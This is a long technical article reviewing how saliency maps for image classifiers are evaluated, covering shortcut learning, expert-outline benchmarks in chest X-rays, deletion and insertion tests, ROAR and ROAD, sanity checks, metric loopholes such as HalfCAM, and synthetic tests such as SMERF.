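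The neural network also used a shortcut, partly recognising aeroplanes by the padding that the software had added to make the photographs square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. The researchers had overlooked the shortcut when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only when they clustered the maps by computer. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. The same clustering method showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by a horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide pictures.

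A shortcut can be an ordinary part of the scene as well as an oddity like a copyright tag. The classifier in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recognised boats by water and trains by rails. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested a range of ImageNet models and found that they could classify many images from the background alone. It measured this dependence by comparing the models' accuracy when an object appeared on a background from its own class with their accuracy when the background was random. Models often misclassified images when the background suggested a different class.

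Wienholt and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays by Zech, whose pneumonia network sometimes used the "L" and "R" markers, and by DeGrave, who found that some COVID-19 diagnoses relied on the same markers and on the brightness of the image borders. In 2026, Wienholt's team found another shortcut when their models wrongly diagnosed one patient with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and all four attribution methods they compared highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube predicts the diagnosis well in the training data but doesn't help find patients who still need treatment.

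A classifier can depend on both the object and an artifact. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct answers from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray classifier. They judged that 95% of the maps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality but noted artifact-driven attention in 9%, so at least four maps must have fallen into both groups. The pointing game can score such a map as a hit without detecting the artifact.

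Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to compute saliency maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that models with shortcuts do well on their test sets and then fail in the real world, where a boat may be on a trailer instead of in the water. If researchers choose their attribution method by how often it marks the object, they risk choosing one that hides these shortcuts. Kim and colleagues built SMERF, a set of simulated tests, partly to avoid this problem.

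### Outlines by radiologists

In medicine, experts draw the outlines. The best-known benchmark is CheXlocalize, which Adriel Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the study compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions, and the methods consistently did worse.

*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which two board-certified radiologists outlined the findings in 668 test X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then marked the same images to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM produced the maps for the classifier, a convolutional network called DenseNet121. Averaged over nine findings, the maps' highest point fell inside the outline 59.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the radiologists. Picking a square at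 random on an 8 by 8 grid would score 11.9%.

Some of the shortfall may come from the maps. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the researchers suspected the maps were too coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, concluded that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". That is a reasonable warning to a doctor who expects the red patch to show where the disease is. But as with the brain tumours in Asare's benchmark, the match may be poor because the classifier used other parts of the image, not because the maps are wrong.

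Wienholt and colleagues later applied Grad-CAM to the same X-rays with a different network, EfficientNetV2-S. On the nine findings that Gosai and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's hit rate averages about 39%, roughly 21 points lower than with DenseNet121. The method and the outlines were the same, so the score depends on the model as well as on the quality of the explanation.

Wienholt's team also built a network whose maps are faithful by design. It cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately, and averages the results:

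$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of patch $i$ for a given disease, and $Z$ is the score for the whole image. Since the patches do not interact, each $z_i$ is that patch's exact contribution to the output. The network distinguished patients with and without each condition about as well as the ordinary EfficientNetV2-S. Although its maps show exact contributions, their hit rate against the expert outlines was only 48.5% over ten findings, compared with 81.4% for the radiologists. Some misses may be due to the size of the patches.

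An enlarged heart shows how this can happen. Radiologists outline the whole heart, and the benchmark radiologists hit that outline 97% of the time, while the patch network's maps hit it only 27% of the time. Wienholt and colleagues explain that saliency maps tend to highlight the edges of the heart, which are the most useful part for telling a large heart from a normal one. An edge patch may have its highest point just outside the outline. In that case the model still depends on the heart, so the proxy assumption is roughly true, but the outline is a poor template for the map.

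The experts' scores also vary widely. Their hit rate was 100% for a collapsed lung but only 51% for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. A map that misses the outline of a consolidation half the time therefore does about as well as a radiologist.

A model can also get a high hit rate by habitually choosing the same area. Gosai and colleagues showed general-purpose models chest X-rays with a grid and asked them to name the square where a disease was most prominent. For an enlarged heart, GPT-4 nearly always chose central squares and was right 89.1% of the time. GPT-5's answers varied more, in line with the true positions, but only 72.0% were right. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on fluid in the lungs, where the centre is often wrong. The models gave grid squares rather than saliency maps, but the scoring rule is nearly the same and has the same weakness as it did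 with Zhang and colleagues' photographs.

### Checking that the model used the marked region

A benchmark from 2026 replaces the proxy assumption with an experiment. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, took three collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They turned each finding into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows evidence of an enlarged heart. A question entered their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, only if the model passed three checks:

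- The model answers the question correctly.
- When image-editing software removes the finding from the box, the model changes its answer.
- When the software edits the rest of the image and leaves the box alone, the model keeps its answer.

A model passes the checks on both edits only if the content of the box decides the answer. Suppose the box contains the bat from the earlier two-cue example. A model that can answer from either cue alone fails the check on the box, and a model that needs both cues fails the check on the background.

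That conclusion still depends on how good the edits are. If the software repaints the background but leaves a marker or a tube in place, the model may still be relying on that object. If the box contains both the finding and a tube, removing both can change the answer because the tube is gone rather than the finding, even though the box is still the right region. The checks also show only that something in the box mattered, not that all of it did.

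Only 2.3% of the samples were both correct and grounded in this sense for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a version of it with medical training. Shortcuts do not explain all of the remaining 95% or more, which also include wrong answers and cases where the software failed to remove the finding convincingly. A model that tends to answer "yes" whatever the image shows would also pass the first check and fail the second.

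The final benchmark has 3,940 samples from six models, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues tested eleven existing attribution methods on it. The table shows the IoU percentages on direct answers for some of these methods and for MedFocus, the team's own.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
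| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest score of the existing methods on two of the collections, but only because its boxes covered almost the whole image. They therefore contained 99.9% or more of the experts' regions. On ImaGenome, only 39% of the area it marked belonged to the finding.

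For some other methods, IoU may be low because a faithful map marks only the part of the expert box that decided the answer. Such a map would have low recall (the share of the expert box that the map covers) but high precision (the share of the marked area that lies inside the box). Occlusion partly fits this description on ImaGenome, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 37%. On VinDr-CXR, its precision was only 22%, so most of what it marked lay outside a region that the edits had shown to be decisive. The older benchmarks could not provide this kind of evidence against the maps.

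The cut-off for turning maps into boxes explains part of the result. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and model, the average IoU of Integrated Gradients doubled from 13.2% to 26.4%, and that of occlusion rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. MedFocus averaged 37.9%. It blacks out the box around each anatomical region on a fixed list, such as the left lung or the heart, and picks the region or group of regions whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. The list comes from ImaGenome, which may account for some of MedFocus's large lead on that dataset.

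### When an outline is a fair standard

The checks in MedGround-Bench suggest how to rescue outline scores more generally. Suppose an experiment on the model shows that it depends on the object in $p$ of 100 images, and the map marks the object in $h$ of them. The number of images in which the map is wrong about the model, $d$, then has limits on both sides:

$$|p - h| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(p + h,\; 200 - p - h)$$

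In the example with $p = 70$, a score of 70 is compatible with 0 to 60 errors, which is why the faithful map and the poor map could get the same score. With $p = 95$, a score of 95 allows at most 10 errors, and a score of 60 means at least 35. So if the proxy assumption is nearly true, both high and low scores are informative. But $p$ has to come from experiments on the model, because accuracy alone does not determine it.

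The assumption is also safer for some questions than for others. If a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant on the same plain, the grass is unlikely to explain why the model scores "zebra" above "elephant", so a contrastive map should mark the animals. Zhang and colleagues' harder subset, in which every picture contains a second kind of object, is closer to this situation than their full collection.

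Even when nobody knows $p$, a low score is worth investigating because it means that the map is wrong, the model depends on something unexpected, or the outline is a poor template, as with the enlarged heart. If several different methods mark the same spot outside the object, as they did with the chest tube, the model probably depends on that spot, and editing it will usually show whether it does. A high score doesn't point to anything to investigate, and only experiments with people can show whether it predicts any benefit to users.

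### Masks of what people find important

An outline gives every part of an object equal weight, but people consider some parts more important than others. They might say they recognise a ship by its sails or bow. Some researchers therefore collect importance masks, in which people mark the parts that matter to them, or record where people look. Averaging over several people gives a graded mask, which is a fairer standard for a map that highlights the edges of a heart or the sails of a ship. The mask can also include surroundings that people find informative.

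Such a mask still reflects human judgment, so comparing a map with it measures plausibility in finer detail. A map that correctly shows the model relied on a source tag would score badly, because the tag lies outside the mask. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* warns that normal anatomy or an artifact may have produced the activation in its own Grad-CAM maps of bone and joint X-rays.

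People's masks also share biases that have little to do with the disease. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking on chest X-rays. The correlation between one radiologist's gaze map and the average of the others was 0.632, while various Grad-CAM maps reached between 0.194 and 0.437. Correcting for the general tendency to look at the middle of the image reduced the agreement among radiologists to 0.028. Most of their agreement therefore came from looking at the centre, so a saliency map could match their gaze maps fairly well just by being bright there.

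## Testing a map when the right answer is unknown

Xiong and colleagues needed boxes from experts before they could edit chest X-rays and see whether a model changed its answer. Two other kinds of test don't require knowing the ground truth. The first uses the saliency map to choose which pixels to remove. If the map ranks pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly, whatever they show. A map that marks a copyright tag therefore scores well if the model depends on the tag. The second kind leaves the image alone and damages the model to see whether the map changes too.

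### Deletion and insertion

In *RISE* (2018), Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two best-known image tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
3. Set the highest-ranked group of pixels to a constant value and run the model again.
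4. Repeat with the next group until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the probability fell early. Suppose a photograph consists of four equal patches, and removing them in the order one map gives produces probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With straight lines between the points, the area is

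$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.2875,$$

or about 0.29. Another map puts the same patches in a different order, which gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and an area of 0.54. By this test the first map is much better.

Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the sharp pixels, most important first. A good map raises the probability early, so here a larger area under the curve is better.

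Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for the insertion test and a constant value for the deletion test. On a plain canvas, a sharp-edged piece of restored photograph can look like a separate object, and the network may classify an oval piece as a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this risk. A constant value suits the deletion test better because blurring a small area hardly affects a good network, which can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

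The paper that introduced RISE, a perturbation method, used both the deletion and insertion tests to judge it. RISE shows the network thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class probability. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM on both deletion area (0.108 against 0.123, where lower is better) and insertion area (0.727 against 0.677, where higher is better). RISE and the deletion test both blank out pixels, which may have given RISE an advantage. This cannot fully explain the result, because a sliding-window method that also covers parts of the image came last, with 0.142 for deletion and 0.662 for insertion.

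Deletion measures the importance of pixels as they are removed cumulatively. The earlier model needs only a bat or a hitter. In a photograph with one patch for each and two patches of grass, removing the bat and the hitter first gives outputs of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.375. An occlusion map gives all four patches an importance of 0, which is right for single removals. But if the software breaks the tie by starting with the grass, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.875, the worst possible score for this model.

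Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps from its own method improved the deletion score, while more spread-out maps improved the insertion score. Its researchers prefer deletion because the first altered images stay close to the original, whereas their version of insertion starts from a black canvas. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. A gradient method with broad maps came first on insertion. A method that masks the cells of a grid and records the fall in the score came first on deletion, as might be expected, since the deletion test works in nearly the same way. That method's maps were also the least stable under slight changes to the image.

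### When a blanked image is the problem

A half-blanked photograph is unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in the model's score may come from the lost evidence or from the strangeness of the image.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

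The proposed remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy on the altered test set. The faster the accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. The researchers also tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, four of them informative, which they deliberately ranked backwards. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, making the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

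Three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better on ROAR than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

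ROAR takes a lot of computation. With 18 methods, three photograph collections, five levels of removal and five networks for each combination, the study required about 1,350 training runs. ROAR also tests a method as a whole, so it cannot show whether an individual map is right.

A deeper problem is that the retrained networks are not the network the maps are supposed to explain. Suppose the original network recognises baseball bats by the hitter. If the maps are faithful, the software erases the hitters, the new network learns to recognise the bats themselves, and accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can cause this. They test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop when the last redundant feature disappears.

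A good map can also score badly because of the hole left by the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole in its place. The retrained network can work out the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a very bad score.

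They describe the leak with information theory. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the set of removed positions and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x'),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. In the example, knowing the side is worth one bit. The remaining pixels reveal nothing about it, so the first term on the right is 0. The position of the hole reveals everything, so the second term is 1. The last term is 0, because anyone who sees the filled image already knows where the hole is. The total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling hid the hole completely, the last term would be 1 and the total 0, as a fair test requires.

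Rong and colleagues found significant leaks with popular methods on real images too. These leaks may partly explain why gradient methods did poorly in ROAR, since randomly removed pixels form no shape that could reveal the class.

The ROAD (Remove And Debias) test replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the gap blends into its surroundings. With this filling, retraining the model made little difference to the results, and skipping it cut computation by up to 99%. The rankings of methods also depended less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

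*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. One likely reason is that removing thin, scattered lines leaves enough neighbouring pixels to reconstruct the missing ones, whereas removing a smooth blob takes out a whole area. A coarse map could therefore score higher than an equally faithful but more precise one.

### Damaging the model instead

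A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. For the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. For the label test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

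Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods barely changed, no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a trained network. Judging maps by eye can be misleading, because a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

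In the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to zero. The bird stayed visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. If the software displays only absolute values, a viewer could easily mistake the randomized network's map for a genuine explanation.

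Whether a method passes can depend on how one measures the change in its maps. Grad-CAM passed, but on SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images, its maps of the damaged network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds these results. Adebayo and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of images that each show only a handwritten digit. A network with random weights may respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and the correct map for the trained network also marks the digit. The two maps can therefore be alike even if the attribution method is sound. The same may apply to ImageNet, where photographs often show a single object in the centre.

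They therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. For one task, they joined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a certain group of classes. The guided backpropagation map of the trained network marked only the espresso, while the maps of networks without this training marked both halves. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on the other tasks, which used altered digits.

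Yona and Greenfeld rely mostly on example maps from simple, artificial tasks, but these are enough to refute a general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. They accept that nobody should use a method whose maps are independent of the model, but they worry that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from poor ones.

Guided backpropagation still does poorly on a newer check. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class, using the same image and network. Guided backpropagation's maps had an average similarity of 0.98 on ResNet-50, where 1 means the two maps are identical. Deconvolution, an older relative, scored 0.9999, and standard Integrated Gradients averaged 0.61 over ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The two findings are compatible, since guided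 backpropagation may show which features a network has learned to respond to without showing which class they support. In that case, its map for "baseball bat" would look almost the same as its map for "tennis racket".

### Do the tests agree?

If these tests measure faithfulness, they should roughly agree on which maps are more faithful. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues examined this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), with statistics that psychologists use to judge the reliability of questionnaires. They used one convolutional network, 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, four attribution methods, and an edge detector as a control. Their main measure was the average drop in the class probability over the first 100 pixels removed, about a tenth of each image.

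The best method depended on the colour that replaced the removed pixels. It was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, when the researchers used the average colour, and SHAP when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, so that a good map should keep the probability high, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, then did best, although the edge detector does not use the network.

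The researchers traced the reversal partly to the filling. Painting every pixel along an edge in the average colour changes the contrast but leaves an edge, so removing the top-ranked pixels of an edge-like map does little damage. Such a map also ranks large flat areas last, and repainting them loses little information. The reversal is closely related to the conflict between deletion and insertion. With the same filling, removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order.

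Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on different photographs. They treated each photograph as a judge and computed Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the judges and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every photograph gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method that wins on average may therefore easily lose on the next photograph.

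The researchers stress that all these results come from a single network and from removing single pixels. The results show that the tests can be unreliable, but not how often they are.

Some measures do not use the class score. Zhang and colleagues mask the lowest-ranked pixels, which together account for up to 5% of the map's total importance, and measure how much the network's internal features change. A large change means the network was processing something the map had left out, even if the predicted label stayed the same.

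### A nearly uniform map that scores well

A test is also suspect if a map that contains no information can pass it. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) looked for this flaw in common measures for class activation maps, starting with Average Drop. This measure multiplies the image by the map, which darkens unmarked areas, and records the relative fall in the class probability. A smaller drop is better, so a map that marks everything gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged.

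An existing measure, ADCC, is supposed to close this loophole. It combines Average Drop ($AD$) with complexity ($Cmx$), which is the average value of the map, and coherency ($Coh$), which is the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the masked image:

$$ADCC = 3\left(\frac{1}{Coh} + \frac{1}{1-Cmx} + \frac{1}{1-AD}\right)^{-1}$$

The score is a harmonic mean, so one very poor component greatly lowers it. A map that marks everything has a complexity of 1, so it fails.

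The Bologna team exploited the formula with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by HalfCAM halves its brightness, and many networks still perform well on the darker image. If the probability does not fall at all, $AD$ is 0, $Cmx$ is 0.5, and $Coh$ is 1 because HalfCAM is the same for every image. The ADCC is then 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. In tests with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of genuine class activation maps.

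HalfCAM scored low on ROAD, as it should. The Bologna version of ROAD removes the least important 20% of pixels and, separately, the most important 20%, then subtracts the second resulting probability from the first. It repeats this at 40%, 60% and 80% and averages the differences. Nearly all pixels in HalfCAM are tied, so the average is close to 0. The team's own measure, ARCC, replaces $1-AD$ in the ADCC formula with the ROAD score. A ROAD score of 0.05 would give HalfCAM an ARCC of 3/(1 + 2 + 20), or 0.13.

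ARCC keeps the other two components because ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of one map to the power of 1/8, the faint areas became much brighter but the order stayed the same. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A viewer would also notice the change, because the coloured area would look much larger.

To test the measures, the team compared them with known answers. They pasted geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds for all six classes came from the same pool, so only the shape could reveal the class. They made maps with ten attribution methods and correlated each measure with the map's similarity to the shape's true outline. ARCC had the highest correlation. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with a different kind of known answer,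 ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. Average Drop, though widely used, had the lowest correlation on both collections.

The case against Average Drop is strong, since it fails with HalfCAM and on both sets of known answers. The evidence that ARCC is better than ROAD is weaker, because ARCC's complexity component rewards small maps and many of the pasted shapes were deliberately small, so the collection may have favoured ARCC. A shape's outline can also be a poor template if, for example, a network recognises a triangle by its corners.

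### Rankings in the 2026 benchmarks

Most early tests used convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to eight networks, one convolutional and seven from the vision transformer family, using the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by their scores in the pointing game. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where chance would give 0. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50, the convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM ranked first of ten on ResNet-50 and last on EfficientViT-B2.

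These ranks depend on the proxy assumption, but the two faithfulness measures in the benchmark did not transfer well either. The Faithfulness Estimate for Grad-CAM was 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT. Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure, blanks random sets of pixels, adds up the map's scores for each set, and correlates the sums with the changes in the model's output. Its results did not differ significantly among the methods (p = 0.57).

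The settings probably explain much of this failure. Each set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so the output may hardly have changed. The team used only 20 sets per image, and correlations between unrelated quantities computed from 20 pairs have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23. The benchmark scores varied from image to image by 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance would produce. The team also converted all maps to absolute values, which removes the difference between evidence for and against the class. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, but anyone who uses the measure this way will get similarly uninformative scores.

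A saliency map can be stable without being faithful. A completely uniform map, for example, would be perfectly stable. On the standard vision transformer in the benchmark, attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, produced the most stable maps, but they were nearly flat and located objects poorly.

Kavak and Wachinger compared fifteen methods on nine measures, using three photograph collections and two networks. The table shows average scores for some of the methods that ran on both networks. The monotonicity correlation is higher when pixels with higher scores in the saliency map have more effect on the network's output.

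| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Monotonicity correlation | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.252 | 0.670 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.375 | 0.690 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.203 | 0.709 |
| Guided IG | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.302 | 0.820 |
| Expected Gaussian IG | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.851 |

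Among these five, plain gradients rank last on deletion and second on insertion. Guided IG, a version of Integrated Gradients with a path that adapts to the network, ranks last on insertion and second in the pointing game. Someone could make either method look good by choosing the measure on which it ranks second.

Expected Gaussian IG, the team's own method, is an exception to this pattern. It averages Integrated Gradients over 16 baselines of random noise, and it came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two. Part of its advantage may come from the fact that the method and the perturbation tests represent missing information in similar ways. The tests filled in the removed parts of each image with the average colour of the training images. Random noise averages out to a mid-grey, which is likely to be closer to that colour than black is. That similarity would not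 explain why the method's maps also changed most with the class.

### What a passed test means

A deletion score means little without a comparison, because even random removal eventually destroys the image. A useful result might be that, on ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, greying out the pixels a method ranks highest lowers the class probability faster than greying out random pixels or the pixels along edges. That would support the conclusion that the method tends to find pixels whose removal affects that network's output. Extending the conclusion to a transformer, or to another way of replacing the removed pixels, would require a new test.

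An average result is also a poor guide to any single map, because the rankings in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment varied so much between photographs. It is safer to test the map itself. The picture archivist with the umbrella labelled "baseball bat" could cover the red patch and then, one at a time, ten other patches of the same size, using both grey and blur. If the label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when she covers the red patch and barely changes when she covers the others, she can say that the label depends on what is in the red patch. To say that the patch is enough on its own, she would have to keep it and cover everything else.

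Passing a sanity check supports only the claim that the map changes when the model or its training changes. The map may still mark the wrong pixels. Failing is more informative if the trained and damaged networks should have produced different maps for the images tested. In that case, the method is unsuitable for finding out what the network has learned from such images.

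## Building test cases where the right answer is known

An archivist who covers patches of a photograph learns something about one map, but she still doesn't know what a fully correct map would have looked like. To find out, some researchers build the images themselves, so that only one feature can explain the model's answer. Their recipe has five steps:

1. Plant a feature in the images, such as a stamp in a corner.
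2. Make the label depend on that feature alone.
3. Train a model on the labelled images.
4. Change the planted feature, and separately everything else, to verify that the model depends on the feature.
5. Compute saliency maps for the model and score how much of each map falls on the feature.

The fourth step matters most, because researchers control the images but not what a model learns from them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how this step can go wrong. Adebayo's group had built a collection of dog and bird images in which the background always predicted the animal. Their model did well on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images and found that it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on the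 two together. A map that marked the dog could therefore have been correct. Unless researchers test which features the model uses, treating a planted feature as the right answer is another form of the proxy assumption.

### SMERF: a letter and two boxes

Kim and colleagues' SMERF reduces the baseball photograph to simple shapes. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels, and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter stands for the bat, the small box for the hitter and the large box for the glove. The letter can be A, B or missing, and each box can be present or missing. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which the researchers call buckets.

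One of seven rules then determines the label. Buckets that a rule does not label are excluded, such as images without a letter when the rule requires one.

| Objects involved | The label is 1 if | Buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | the large box is present | 12 |
| Letter | the letter is B | 8 |
| Both boxes | both boxes are present | 12 |
| All three | with a small box: the large box is present too; without one: the letter is B | 10 |
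| All three | with a large box: the small box is present too; without one: the letter is B | 10 |
| All three | with a small box: the letter is B; without one: the large box is present | 10 |
| All three | with a large box: the letter is B; without one: the small box is present | 10 |

The researchers trained a separate network on each rule and checked it on new images from every bucket. Many buckets differ by a single object, so a network that is right in all of them must change its answer when a relevant object appears and keep it when an irrelevant one does. The networks classified every test image correctly for the two single-object rules, and at least 90% of the images in every bucket for the others.

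Two scores compare a map with the rule, both using the calculation behind the energy-based pointing game. The primary attribution focus level (PAFL) is the share of the map's total that falls on the relevant objects, and the secondary level (SAFL) is the share on the irrelevant ones. A method succeeds in a bucket if its PAFL is above 0.5 and fails if its SAFL exceeds its PAFL. Suppose a map gives a value of 1 to each of the 247 pixels of a relevant object, 0.8 to each of the 100 pixels of an irrelevant one, and 0.001 to the other 3,749 pixels. The PAFL is 247/330.7, or 0.75, and the SAFL is 0.24. Computing the IoU from only the top 247 pixels would instead give the map a perfect 1, because the strong patch on the irrelevant object would be left out.

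Kim and colleagues tested fifteen variants of well-known attribution methods. For the single-object rules, most had an average PAFL above 0.5, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the network ignored the additional ones. Only one variant of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline image, succeeded for both rules in every bucket that contained relevant and irrelevant objects.

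The five rules with several objects were harder. The methods that had done best, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, now averaged close to 0.5, and Grad-CAM dropped further. Only one method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded in all buckets for any of these rules. It did so only on the rule that needs both boxes, where just two buckets contain relevant and irrelevant objects together.

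The answer key for the conditional rules is debatable, because it lists the objects a person would consult when applying the rule. In one rule, for example, a large box makes the small box decisive. An image with a large box and an A has the label 0, and it would still be 0 without the large box, because the letter is A. The key nevertheless requires the map to mark the large box. A map that measures the effect of removing objects could fail this item even if it measured that effect correctly.

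But the methods also failed where both senses agree. For the same rule, 13 of the 15 variants scored lowest on images with a large box and a B. Removing the box from such an image changes the label from 0 to 1, while removing the B does not change the label. Yet most of the maps gave more weight to the B.

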